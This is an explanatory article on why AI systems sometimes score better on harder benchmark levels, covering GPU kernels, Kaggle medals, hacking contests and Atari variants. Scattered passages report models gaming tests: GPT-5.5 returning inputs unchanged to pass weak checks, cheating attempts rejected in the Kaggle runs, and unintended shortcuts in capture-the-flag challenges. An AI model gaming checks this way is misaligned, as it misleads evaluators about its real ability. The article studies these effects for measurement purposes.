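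### More attempts and repaired tasks

The pattern held when models had more than one attempt. Ouyang and colleagues let R1 revise each program over ten rounds, with error messages and timings as feedback, and its fast_1 scores rose to 43% on Level 1, 72% on Level 2 and 18% on Level 3. Its code was now correct on 95% of Level 1 tasks and 92% of Level 2 tasks, so the gap between those two levels again came from speed. DeepSeek V3 had done slightly worse on Level 2 than on Level 1 with one attempt. With ten independent attempts it did slightly better on Level 2, at 14% against 11%, but that is a difference of three tasks and could easily be chance.

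The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, reports that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, so starting a kernel could take longer than running it. This may have exaggerated the benefit of merging operations, since a merged program starts fewer kernels. The lab resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. For example, a task that replaces negative numbers with zero went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. The lab also repaired Level 2 sequences whose steps cancelled each other out.

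METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made larger changes in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. It removed 45 flawed tasks and added a Level 5 with 14 tasks based on recent AI models. It also replaced fast_p with the average speed-up, which gives little credit for code that is only slightly faster than the reference. METR built an agent that usually made 300 attempts per task, and with it OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speed-up of 1.81. The best results from models in the original study averaged 1.05.

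METR warns that even these results come from beating simple PyTorch programs, which is much easier than beating code that specialists have already optimized. It estimates that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years making each model design run efficiently. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known expert kernel, to new requirements. Success at the high levels is therefore limited evidence of ability, because even a task with a very advanced network can have a reference program that is easy to beat.

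### The pattern in 2026

By 2026 the reversal against ordinary PyTorch had become more general. *Kernel-Smith* gave its own model and seven others 40 rounds to improve each program, and all eight had their highest fast_1 score on Level 2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70%, 99% and 62% on the three levels, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78%, 95% and 50%. (Two of the other models have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying mistake.)

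Better correctness probably explains why the reversal spread. In the original study, weak models often failed Level 2 because their code was incorrect, whatever its speed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct code for 100%, 100% and 98% of the tasks. Once nearly all the code is correct, fast_1 mostly measures how much room the reference code leaves for speedup. *Kernel Foundry* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports the same gap between correctness and speed on Level 1, where 98% of its programs were correct but only 41% were faster than PyTorch.

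The results of Hogan and colleagues are less consistent. They give the share of correct programs that beat each reference:

| Agent's model | Program to beat | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary PyTorch | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | torch.compile | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary PyTorch | 89% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | torch.compile | 82% | 52% |

For both models, switching to torch.compile made Level 2 look harder relative to Level 1, as in the original study. But the agents attempted only some of the tasks, and the one using GPT-5.2 learned to cancel convolutions after early failures, so the gaps between levels may partly reflect which tasks the agents chose.

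Zhang and colleagues made PyTorch harder to beat by turning on TF32, a setting that makes its matrix multiplications much faster but slightly less precise. They also added hidden correctness tests to catch shortcuts. One Level 1 task was to replace negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs were all positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned them unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

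Shortcuts and hidden errors can't explain the reversal, because they were more common on Level 1. At least one model's program failed the hidden tests on 26 Level 1 tasks, but on only seven Level 2 tasks. Even with both changes, all seven models beat PyTorch more often on Level 2 than on Level 1. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of Level 1 tasks, 65% of Level 2 tasks and 32% of Level 3 tasks.

GPT-5.5's average speed-ups on the three levels were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.92, where a value below 1 means slower than PyTorch. It had the most wins on Level 2 but the lowest average, because its losses there were larger. Before the two changes, its Level 2 average was 1.67, and the TF32 setting accounted for nearly all of the drop.

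Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with BF16, a more compact number format that makes matrix multiplications even faster. Memory traffic then takes up a larger share of the running time, so merging steps saves proportionally more. In this format, GPT-5.5's average speed-up was still 0.90 on Level 1, but 1.63 on Level 2.

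## Kaggle competitions: long projects won medals more often than medium ones

Unlike KernelBench, which compares an AI system's work with an existing program, MLE-bench compares it with the work of people who attempted the same task, so the success bar depends on how well those people did. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI built the benchmark from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to train the most accurate machine-learning model for a given problem (*MLE-bench*, 2024). Several early AI systems won medals more often in the longest projects than in medium ones. The difference was usually small, and newer systems don't show it.

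### Labels in hours, scores in medals

The difficulty labels are based on the makers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce "a sensible solution", excluding model training time. The 22 Low competitions were estimated to take under 2 hours, the 38 Medium ones 2 to 10 hours, and the 15 High ones more than 10 hours.

In each competition, the AI system gets a description and a dataset, and usually has 24 hours to submit predictions for a test set. It passes if those predictions would have won at least a bronze medal on the original leaderboard. Under Kaggle's rules, that means finishing in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in larger ones.

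A medal can therefore be easy to win on a long project if most contestants did it badly, or hard to win on a short one if nearly everyone did it well. The comparison with people is also inexact. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers private, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from the public training data. They warn in slides for a 2025 conference that comparisons with the human results are not like for like.

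### The leaderboard

Each entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard combines one or more language models with a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its code and decides what to try next. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents a system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reproduces 28 entries. The table shows some of them and Huawei's own result.

| Scaffold | Model | Low | Medium | High |
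|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2% | 9.0% | 18.7% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 25.4% | 31.1% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% |
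| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% |

Scores are higher on High than on Medium in 8 of the 28 entries. The latest of these eight is from early November 2025. Half of the 16 entries up to then show the reversal, and none of the 12 later ones do. Scores rose on both splits, but much faster on Medium. From R&D-Agent with o1-preview to ScienceFlow, the score rose by 66 percentage points on Medium and 26 on High.

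Other recent results also show medal rates falling from Low to Medium to High competitions. In *Praxist*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 once on every competition. It won medals in 81.8% of the Low competitions, 76.3% of the Medium ones and 53.3% of the High ones. Their own system, PRAXIST, won medals in 90.9%, 81.6% and 60.0%, respectively.

### Half a competition

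With only 15 High competitions, each one is worth 6.7 percentage points. AIDE with o1-preview led by 3.2 points on High, which comes to

0.032 × 15 ≈ 0.5

competitions. In other words, if AIDE had won half a medal less per run on the High split, the reversal would be gone. In the original paper, the same combination of scaffold and model scored 8.8% on Medium and 10.0% on High, a lead of less than a fifth of a competition.

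R&D-Agent with o1-preview had a larger lead on High over Medium, at 9.7 points, or about one and a half High competitions. Its scores are close to 3 medals in 15 High competitions and 3 in 38 Medium ones. If six medals were distributed at random among the 53 competitions, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 33% of the time. An agent with three medals on Medium would need five on High before the gap became unlikely to arise by chance (about 3% of the time).

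The splits are so small that even the expected order is hard to confirm. ScienceFlow's averages are close to 28 wins out of 38 on Medium and 7 out of 15 on High, a gap of 27 percentage points. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Why more runs don't help much

The leaderboard's standard errors make the reversal look more certain than this. For AIDE with o1-preview, they are 0.4 points on Medium and 1.3 on High, so a lead of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

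But these errors measure only how much the scores vary between runs on the same competitions. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview 16 times. Running it a thousand times would give a very precise score for these 15 High competitions, but would not show how AIDE would do on 15 others. The benchmark would need more long projects to show whether they are easier for AI systems than medium ones in general.

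Adding more AI systems has the same limitation. If the makers happened to pick two or three long projects that suit AI, every system would benefit. Eight reversals on the same 15 competitions are therefore much weaker evidence than eight reversals on different ones. The systems also have a lot in common, since three of the eight entries with a reversal use R&D-Agent and two use AIDE.

### Some long projects were quick wins

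Results for individual competitions give a better idea of what may have happened. *ScienceFlow* lists which competitions its system won in at least one of three runs, and how long it took on average to produce its first medal-winning result. From those times one can work out roughly how much of each split it had won after a given number of hours:

| Time | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 13% | 40% |
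| 4 hours | 68% | 32% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 77% | 50% | 47% |
| 24 hours | 82% | 76% | 47% |

In the first row, Medium is well behind High, as in the early leaderboard entries, but by eight hours Medium is ahead. ScienceFlow won medals in seven of the 15 High competitions, six of them within two hours. In the last hour of the 24-hour runs, it was still winning its first medals in some Medium competitions.

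The High split seems to mix a few competitions that AI systems can win quickly with others that are out of reach. Weak systems win only the quick ones, which make up a larger share of High than of Medium. Stronger systems also win the slower ones, most of which are Medium. This would explain why the reversal appears with weak systems and disappears with stronger ones.

This pattern is only suggestive, however. The gap at two hours would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and other cutoffs show a smaller gap or none. ScienceFlow also has no access to its test scores, so if it had to stop after two hours, it might submit something other than its best attempt. It is also much newer than AIDE, which may have won different competitions in 2024.

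The quickest medal was in a High competition about predicting how mRNA vaccine molecules break down. ScienceFlow reached a medal-winning result in about four minutes, on a project the makers thought would take an engineer more than ten hours.

Such mismatches may arise partly because the labels leave out training time, which counts towards an AI system's 24 hours. The mRNA competition has only 2,400 training examples. A Medium competition with 7 million images to classify may need less programming, but ScienceFlow took 23 hours to win a medal in it. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because telling icebergs from ships in about 1,600 radar images took just as long.

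### How good a medal-winning result has to be

Two competitions scored by AUROC show how much the score needed for a medal varies. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on AUROC, and a perfect model scores 1. In a Low competition with artificial tabular data, ScienceFlow averaged 0.988 but won no medal in three runs. In a High competition on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, it averaged 0.616 and won a medal at least once.

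In the first competition, the contestants' scores were so close that the top score was barely above the median. In the second, a medal required only a modest improvement on guessing. The brain-tumour test set has only about 59 cases. If about half of them have the genetic feature, guessing would score 0.616 or more about 6% of the time.

The number of teams could matter as well. A system that beats 70% of the teams would win a medal in a contest with 200 teams but miss one in a contest with 1,000. If long projects discouraged people from entering, those contests may have had fewer teams, making medals easier to win. Chan and colleagues list the amount of data in each competition but not the number of teams, so their paper doesn't show whether this happened. A fixed threshold, such as beating the median team, would avoid the problem. AIDE with o1-preview beat the median team in 29.4% of its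 attempts, but the paper doesn't break that figure down by level.

Age is a less promising explanation. Old competitions should be easier for AI systems, which can use methods that the original contestants didn't have. Chan and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating how long each project would take an engineer today. Every High competition dates from 2019 or later, while some Medium ones go back to 2013, so age should have made High harder. Age does seem to matter within the High split, where ScienceFlow won medals in six of the eight competitions from 2019 to 2021 but in only one of the seven from 2022 to 2024.

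### Leaked answers and faulty competitions

The benchmark's maintainers have found that four competitions give away answers in the files the AI system receives. One is Low (predicting which requests for free pizza succeed), two are Medium (recognizing gestures and outlining structures in kidney images) and one is High (locating smartphones precisely).

The leaks are spread fairly evenly. A system that won medals in all four affected competitions only because of the leaks would gain 4.5 points on Low, 5.3 on Medium and 6.7 on High. The gain on High is 1.4 points larger than the gain on Medium, which is less than half of AIDE's lead. The effect could be larger if a system exploited only some of the leaks, since a medal in the smartphone competition alone adds twice as many points as that lead. There is no sign that AIDE exploited the leak in that competition, and ScienceFlow never won a medal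 there.

Faults that make a competition harder may matter more, because the two clearest cases are both Medium competitions. In one, on speech recognition, the test set contained many more kinds of label than it should have. In the other, on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, some test molecules were missing from a data file. If, without the fault, AIDE had won a medal in every run of just one of these competitions, its Medium score would have been 11.1%, close to its 11.7% on High. ScienceFlow won a medal on a corrected version of the speech competition in about an hour and a half.

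Cheating can also distort the scores. Li and colleagues rejected more than 90,000 of PRAXIST's attempts as contaminated. In nine competitions this ruled out its best result, and in four of those the replacement earned a lower medal or none. For Claude Code, a separate check for severe cheating left five competitions without a score. Li and colleagues also reported PRAXIST's highest-scoring valid attempt in each competition, which is more generous than grading one attempt that the system chose without seeing its test score.

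A system may also remember winning solutions, since many are public. Chan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognize. Its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between how familiar the model was with a competition and how well it did. These tests covered one model from 2024 and didn't separate results by level, so ScienceFlow's four-minute medal may still have come partly from memory.

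## Hacking contests: professional challenges solved where collegiate ones were not

On Kaggle, AIDE's lead on long projects was about half a competition. The reversal in OpenAI's hacking tests looks starker, since o1-preview solved some professional challenges but no collegiate ones. The reversal did not appear when OpenAI tested the same model again three months later.

### Flags, levels and twelve attempts

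In a capture-the-flag contest, the organizers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants prove they broke in by submitting the flag. Every challenge therefore has the same standard for success, so differences in that standard can't explain a reversal here, although they could for GPU code and Kaggle medals. But solvers get the same credit for a flag however they obtain it.

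OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges from such contests, in areas such as web applications and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, an in-house security expert judged whether each one required high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skills. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI used collegiate and professional challenges only if they required at least two linked steps and could not be solved by copying a textbook example, but it did not apply these requirements to high-school challenges. This screening probably removed more collegiate challenges than professional ones, which would bring those two levels closer in difficulty.

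A model had 12 attempts at each challenge and passed if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts at a challenge still has a 46% chance of passing it.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-mini | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |

GPT-4o had shown the same pattern a month earlier. With 10 attempts per challenge, OpenAI reported 19%, 0% and 1%.

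According to a footnote in the September card, the professional scores were higher because the professional set was much larger and its challenges were more varied. The footnote adds that most of the solutions the two models found were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen.

### What a larger set can explain

A larger set of challenges doesn't by itself raise the expected percentage passed. If a model has a chance p of passing each challenge, it will pass a share p of them on average, however many there are. A larger set does make a score of exactly zero less likely, because the chance of failing all n challenges is (1 − p)^n. With p = 2.5%, a model would score zero on 30 challenges about 47% of the time, and on 100 challenges about 8% of the time.

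The same formula shows how much a score of zero rules out. The highest pass rate that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this comes to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model that fails all of 30 challenges could still have a true pass rate of up to about 10% on challenges of that kind. All three professional scores in the table are below 10%.

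The September card doesn't give the number of challenges at each level, but OpenAI's GPT-4o test had 172 in total. If the September total was similar and the professional set was larger than the collegiate one, there were at most 85 collegiate challenges. The upper bound on the collegiate success rate is then at least 3/85, or 3.5%, so the zero doesn't show that the near-final o1-preview was worse at collegiate challenges than at professional ones, where it scored 2.5%. The final version scored 7.3% on professional challenges, so about 41 collegiate challenges would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Eleven would be enough to show that the near-final version found collegiate challenges harder than high-school ones.

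Zeros for three models don't settle the matter either, since the models were related and probably faced much the same challenges.

As on the Kaggle leaderboard, error bars can hide this uncertainty because they reflect only the variation between attempts. If every attempt fails, the error bar runs from 0% to 0%. OpenAI's January 2025 card for o3-mini warns that its ranges can be too narrow when a pass rate is close to 0% or 100%.

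### What variety can explain

Variety in difficulty, unlike size, can raise the expected score. Under the item response formula with a = 1, a model with an ability of 0 would pass 4.7% of the collegiate challenges if they all had a difficulty of 3. If half the professional challenges had a difficulty of 2 and half had a difficulty of 6, their average difficulty would be higher, at 4, but the model would pass 11.9% of the easier half and 0.2% of the harder half, or 6.1% overall.

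The professional challenges are harder on average, but a weak model still scores higher on them because its score depends almost entirely on the easiest challenges in each set. The effect disappears as models improve. A model with an ability of 4 would pass 73% of the collegiate challenges and 50% of the professional ones. The same thing may have happened with the long Kaggle projects.

### Shortcuts and what the label describes

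OpenAI describes one shortcut, in which a model used a simple technique to solve a challenge that the organizers had designed to require an advanced programming technique. Public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so the model probably hadn't copied its answer from a guide. It had some real skill, though not the skill the challenge was meant to test.

Labels like OpenAI's can have this problem. The expert was judging what skills a challenge required, and by the time of the GPT-4.5 card each challenge had to come with a rough solution guide, which describes a route somebody already knows. But a challenge is only as hard as the easiest route the solver can find. If the intended route has a difficulty of 6 and the solver finds an overlooked one with a difficulty of 2, the score reflects the easier route even though the label is based on the harder one. A label based on how many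 contestants solved the challenge would at least account for shortcuts that people found.

Shortcuts can explain why weak models solved any professional challenges, but not why the same models solved no collegiate ones, unless shortcuts were more common at the professional level. They may have been, because more elaborate challenges may offer more unintended solutions, but the card doesn't give shortcut counts by level. If shortcuts were equally common at both levels, they would bring the two pass rates closer together, and the size of each set would then affect which one happened to have no solves. The best test would be to run the models on otherwise identical challenges with the shortcuts removed.

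Unintended routes still affected results in late 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex reports on 11 scenarios in which a model has to work its way through a simulated computer network. GPT-5.2-Codex passed one that no earlier model had, by a route the designers hadn't intended. It also failed two that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had passed. Those failures would be hard to explain if the new pass reflected greater skill.

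### The retest

In December 2024, OpenAI published results for the full o1 model and new ones for o1-preview. The table also includes results from the later cards that give a score for each level.

| Card | Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1-preview, retested | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% |
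| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% |

The December card says that its results differ "slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology". "Slightly" fits o1-preview's high-school score, which rose from 43% to 50%, but not its collegiate score, which rose from 0% to 25%. Luck is a poor explanation for the collegiate change, because a model with a 25% chance of passing each of 30 challenges would fail them all only about once in 5,600 tries.

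So the zero was probably due more to the test than to the model, and the September footnote was explaining a result that was partly an artifact. The December card doesn't describe what changed, but some collegiate challenges may not have been working earlier. In January, OpenAI said it had repaired fewer than 10% of the challenges over time, for startup problems and other bugs. No solver can pass a challenge that won't start, just as none can solve Apple's river crossings with six pairs.

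This is numerically possible, since just under 10% of 172 challenges is 17 and a quarter of the 30 collegiate challenges is seven or eight. But OpenAI doesn't break the repairs down by level, and at least some of them came after the December tests, so faulty challenges are only a plausible cause.

### Was the order restored?

None of the six results from December 2024 onwards shows a reversal. Four follow the order of difficulty for humans, and o1 and o3-mini each score the same on the collegiate and professional levels.

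The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.5 was only 5 points behind o3-mini on collegiate challenges but 19 points behind on professional ones. Unlike GPT-4.5, o3-mini is a reasoning model, so long reasoning may help more on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. Small changes to the test between the two system cards could also have contributed. Instruction following affects the scores too. OpenAI's o1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on collegiate challenges but only 3 points below on professional ones, and OpenAI attributes most of the shortfall to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

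OpenAI's o3 scored 9 points higher on collegiate challenges than on professional ones, a return to the expected order, but this result for a single model is also uncertain. If the sets had 30 and 100 challenges, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Firmer support comes from Pattern Labs, a security company that tested OpenAI's models on its own easy, medium and hard challenges. In the April 2025 card, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. In August, it reported 17 of 18, 8 of 14 and 0 of 4 for GPT-5's reasoning model.

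GPT-5 failed all four hard challenges, which is weak evidence about its pass rate on hard challenges in general. The exact upper bound on that rate is 53%; the 3/n rule would give 75%, but it is inaccurate for so few challenges. The failures are still some evidence that these four were harder than the medium ones, because GPT-5 would fail all four only about 3% of the time if it had the same 57% chance on each as on the medium ones.

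### When the levels are nearly all solved

In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt its contest set. It added newer challenges, removed trivial ones and balanced challenge types across the levels, which reduced the difference in variety described in the 2024 footnote. Models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

OpenAI's August card reports that, on the new set, ChatGPT agent did best on collegiate challenges and o3 on professional ones. The differences may be due to chance, since the July card describes ChatGPT agent as slightly ahead of o3 on one level and slightly behind on the other two.

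OpenAI's success rate on capture-the-flag challenges then rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. By the time of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported only the professional level, partly because models had become so capable. Readers could therefore no longer compare scores across levels.

Keeping the other levels would not have helped for long, because allowing 12 attempts pushes scores towards 100%. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at every collegiate challenge and in 30% of its attempts at every professional one. With 12 attempts at each, it would pass almost 100% of the collegiate challenges and 99% of the professional ones, even though the professional ones are clearly harder for it.

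Single-attempt scores show the difference for longer, but they also reach 100%. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from four contests, and Anthropic runs 35 of them. A summary of the company's results, *Cybench*, lists single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. If the 35 challenges were divided into levels, the last two models would score 100% on every level.

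The 3/n bound also applies here, to failures instead of successes. A model that solves 30 out of 30 collegiate challenges and 100 out of 100 professional ones could still have true failure rates of up to about 10% on similar new collegiate challenges and 3% on similar new professional ones. Either level could therefore be harder for the model, despite the two perfect scores.

By 2026 OpenAI was also testing whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Because the models might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws found between June and August 2026.

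A target's difficulty still affects whether such models succeed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

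## Video games: harder settings that cost nothing and simplified versions that broke the player

OpenAI's collegiate and professional hacking challenges were different tasks. Video games allow matched variants, because a single setting can change one rule without affecting the rest of the game.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, such as points in a game. It starts by acting almost at random and gradually favours actions that led to more reward.

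Researchers often train such programs, called agents, on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Many of these games have a mode switch, which changes things like traffic speed, and a difficulty switch, which can handicap the player. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) report 414 combinations of settings across 48 of the games. The designers chose these settings to entertain people, decades before anyone used them to test AI.

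### Harder settings, similar scores

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN, an influential early system that learns to play from the screen image, on 13 versions of four games. They trained five agents from scratch on each version. The table gives average scores for two of the games after 100 million frames (about 19 days of play at normal speed). The spread is the standard deviation over the five runs.

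| Game | Setting | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Default | 927 | 85 |
| | Moving shields | 980 | 40 |
| | Moving shields and a wider ship | 907 | 57 |
| | Aliens hidden until hit | 568 | 40 |
| Freeway | Default | 32.1 | 0.1 |
| | Cars that change speed | 32.8 | 0.2 |
| | More and faster traffic | 7.5 | 11.5 |

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind three shields. The agents scored 53 points more when the shields moved, although moving shields should be harder to hide behind. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the safer conclusion is that the moving shields didn't lower scores. With a wider ship as well, which is easier for the aliens to hit, the average score stayed within 20 points of the default.

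In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing. Agents scored only 0.7 crossings more with cars that change speed than in the default game, but that gap is several times the spread between runs, so it probably isn't luck. The lead depends on how long the agents train, since after 50 million frames they scored higher in the default game, by 31.4 to 29.9. Cars that change speed seem to make the game slower to learn without limiting how well an agent can eventually play.

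Heavier and faster traffic was much harder, but the average of 7.5 crossings is misleading. The spread was 11.5, so at least one agent must have learned to cross fairly often while others hardly ever managed it. An agent gets no reward until its first crossing, so it has nothing to learn from unless it gets across by luck. The network could handle the traffic. When Farebrother and colleagues started from agents that had already learned the default game, using a training method that discourages overfitting, they reached 25.4 crossings after another 50 million frames, with a spread of only 0.2.

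There are no human scores for these settings, so it isn't certain that people would find them harder. The mode numbers, 1 for heavy traffic and 4 for cars that change speed, aren't a difficulty scale. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 4 inconsistently, once as nearly identical to mode 1 and once as the default game with changing speeds. The scores fit the second description much better.

### Learning a variant and transferring to it

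A variant can be hard to learn from scratch, or hard for an agent that has learned something else. Farebrother and colleagues measured both kinds of difficulty. To test transfer, they trained agents on the default game and then had them play a variant with no further training. All the agents below trained for 50 million frames.

| Variant | Trained and tested on the default | Trained and tested on the variant | Trained on the default, tested on the variant |
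|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 754 | 259 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 699 | 699 | 140 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 699 | 518 | 179 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 73 | 68 | 43 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 31.4 | 29.9 | 15.8 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Moving shields were no harder to learn than still ones, but agents trained with still shields scored 63% less when the shields moved. A low transfer score is therefore poor evidence that a variant is hard, because it may only mean that the variant differs from the game the agents learned. If so, agents should also fail on variants that are easier than that game.

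### HackAtari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most of the changes simplify the game or should make no difference to a person.

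The agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and then played the variants without further training. In the human study, each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variant for 15. Blüml and colleagues say that 160 people completed the study and that they kept data from 128, but they also give the number as 134.

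Some variants hand out more points than the original, so the group corrected for what random play would score:

change = ((V − V₀) − (O − O₀)) / |O − O₀|

O and V are a player's scores on the original and the variant, and O₀ and V₀ are the scores of random play on each. A change of −100% means the player scores no better than random play on the variant.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the sturdiest of the agents that learned from screen images, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. These are some of the uncorrected scores:

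| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong | Opponent often stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
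| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

Eight of IMPALA's ten losses are reversals, since they came among the 13 games that became easier for people. People also did worse on the other two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The Bank Heist variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player. One of the eight reversals is Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 but still counts as a loss because random play scored 90 on the variant.

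IMPALA coped well with stationary cars in Freeway, but in another variant, whose name suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the screen, its score fell from 33 to 11. Two other agents, which had done badly when the cars stopped elsewhere, made 39 and 40 crossings in this variant, more than in the original game. How easy the road is to cross can't explain this pattern.

### The opponent's paddle

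Pong is a simple version of table tennis, and its score is the points won minus the points lost. The computer's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, so its height is usually a good guide to the ball's height.

Earlier work, which Blüml and colleagues build on, found that agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. This is a shortcut, like the unintended routes in OpenAI's hacking contests. It works in the original game because the paddle and the ball move together, so the score doesn't show which one the agent is following. Maps of the parts of the image that influence an agent's decisions don't show this either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

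In the HackAtari variant, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the opponent easier to beat, because it can't start moving back into position until the agent has returned the ball. But it also means the agent can't use the paddle's position to tell where the ball is. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and four of the other five agents that learned from screen images also went from winning to losing. The fifth, IMPALA, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of IMPALA's design and training might explain this, but they didn't test them one at a time.

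Kangaroo probably involves a different problem. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, and she also earns points by punching monkeys. The simplified variant removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which gives her a safe path to the joey. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, so the variant took away what they had learned to do for points. People who had read the instructions knew that the joey was the goal.

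The group also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the raw image. These agents were much less sensitive to colour changes. The best one, which decides using simple branching rules, kept its losses below 30% on nine of the 15 games. None of the object-based agents matched people overall.

### Easier or just unfamiliar?

The agents also failed when a change made the game neither easier nor harder. When only the colour of the player's boxer changed in Boxing, all the agents that learned from screen images went from winning easily to losing narrowly. In River Raid, changing the colours cut IMPALA's score from 17,421 to 721. The agents' failures on simplified games are therefore better evidence of overfitting to the original games than of difficulty with easier ones.

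HackAtari's agents never trained on the simplified games, so the results don't show how hard those games are to learn. Freeway with stationary cars would probably be easier to learn than the original. A random player gets across about once every two games, compared with never in the original, so a new agent would find its first reward sooner.

The comparison with people is also uneven. People, unlike the agents, could keep learning while they played the variant. They always played it last, when they had the most practice, and the sample instruction page for Freeway stated that the cars had stopped. With only eight or nine people per game, the uncertainty ranges for the original and the variant overlap in nine of the 15 games, including Pong.

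Practice and instructions can't easily explain the largest gains, however. With stationary cars, people made 35.8 crossings on average, while professional game testers in an earlier study made 29.6 in the original game. The variant was easier for people, but most agents did far worse on it.

Further training would narrow the gap, but slowly. In Farebrother and colleagues' test of moving shields, another 10 million frames of training raised the transferred agents' score from 259 to 618. New agents scored only 204 after the same amount of training, so the earlier training had helped. But 10 million frames is about 46 hours of play, and the people in the HackAtari study had 15 minutes.

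### Language models in StarCraft II

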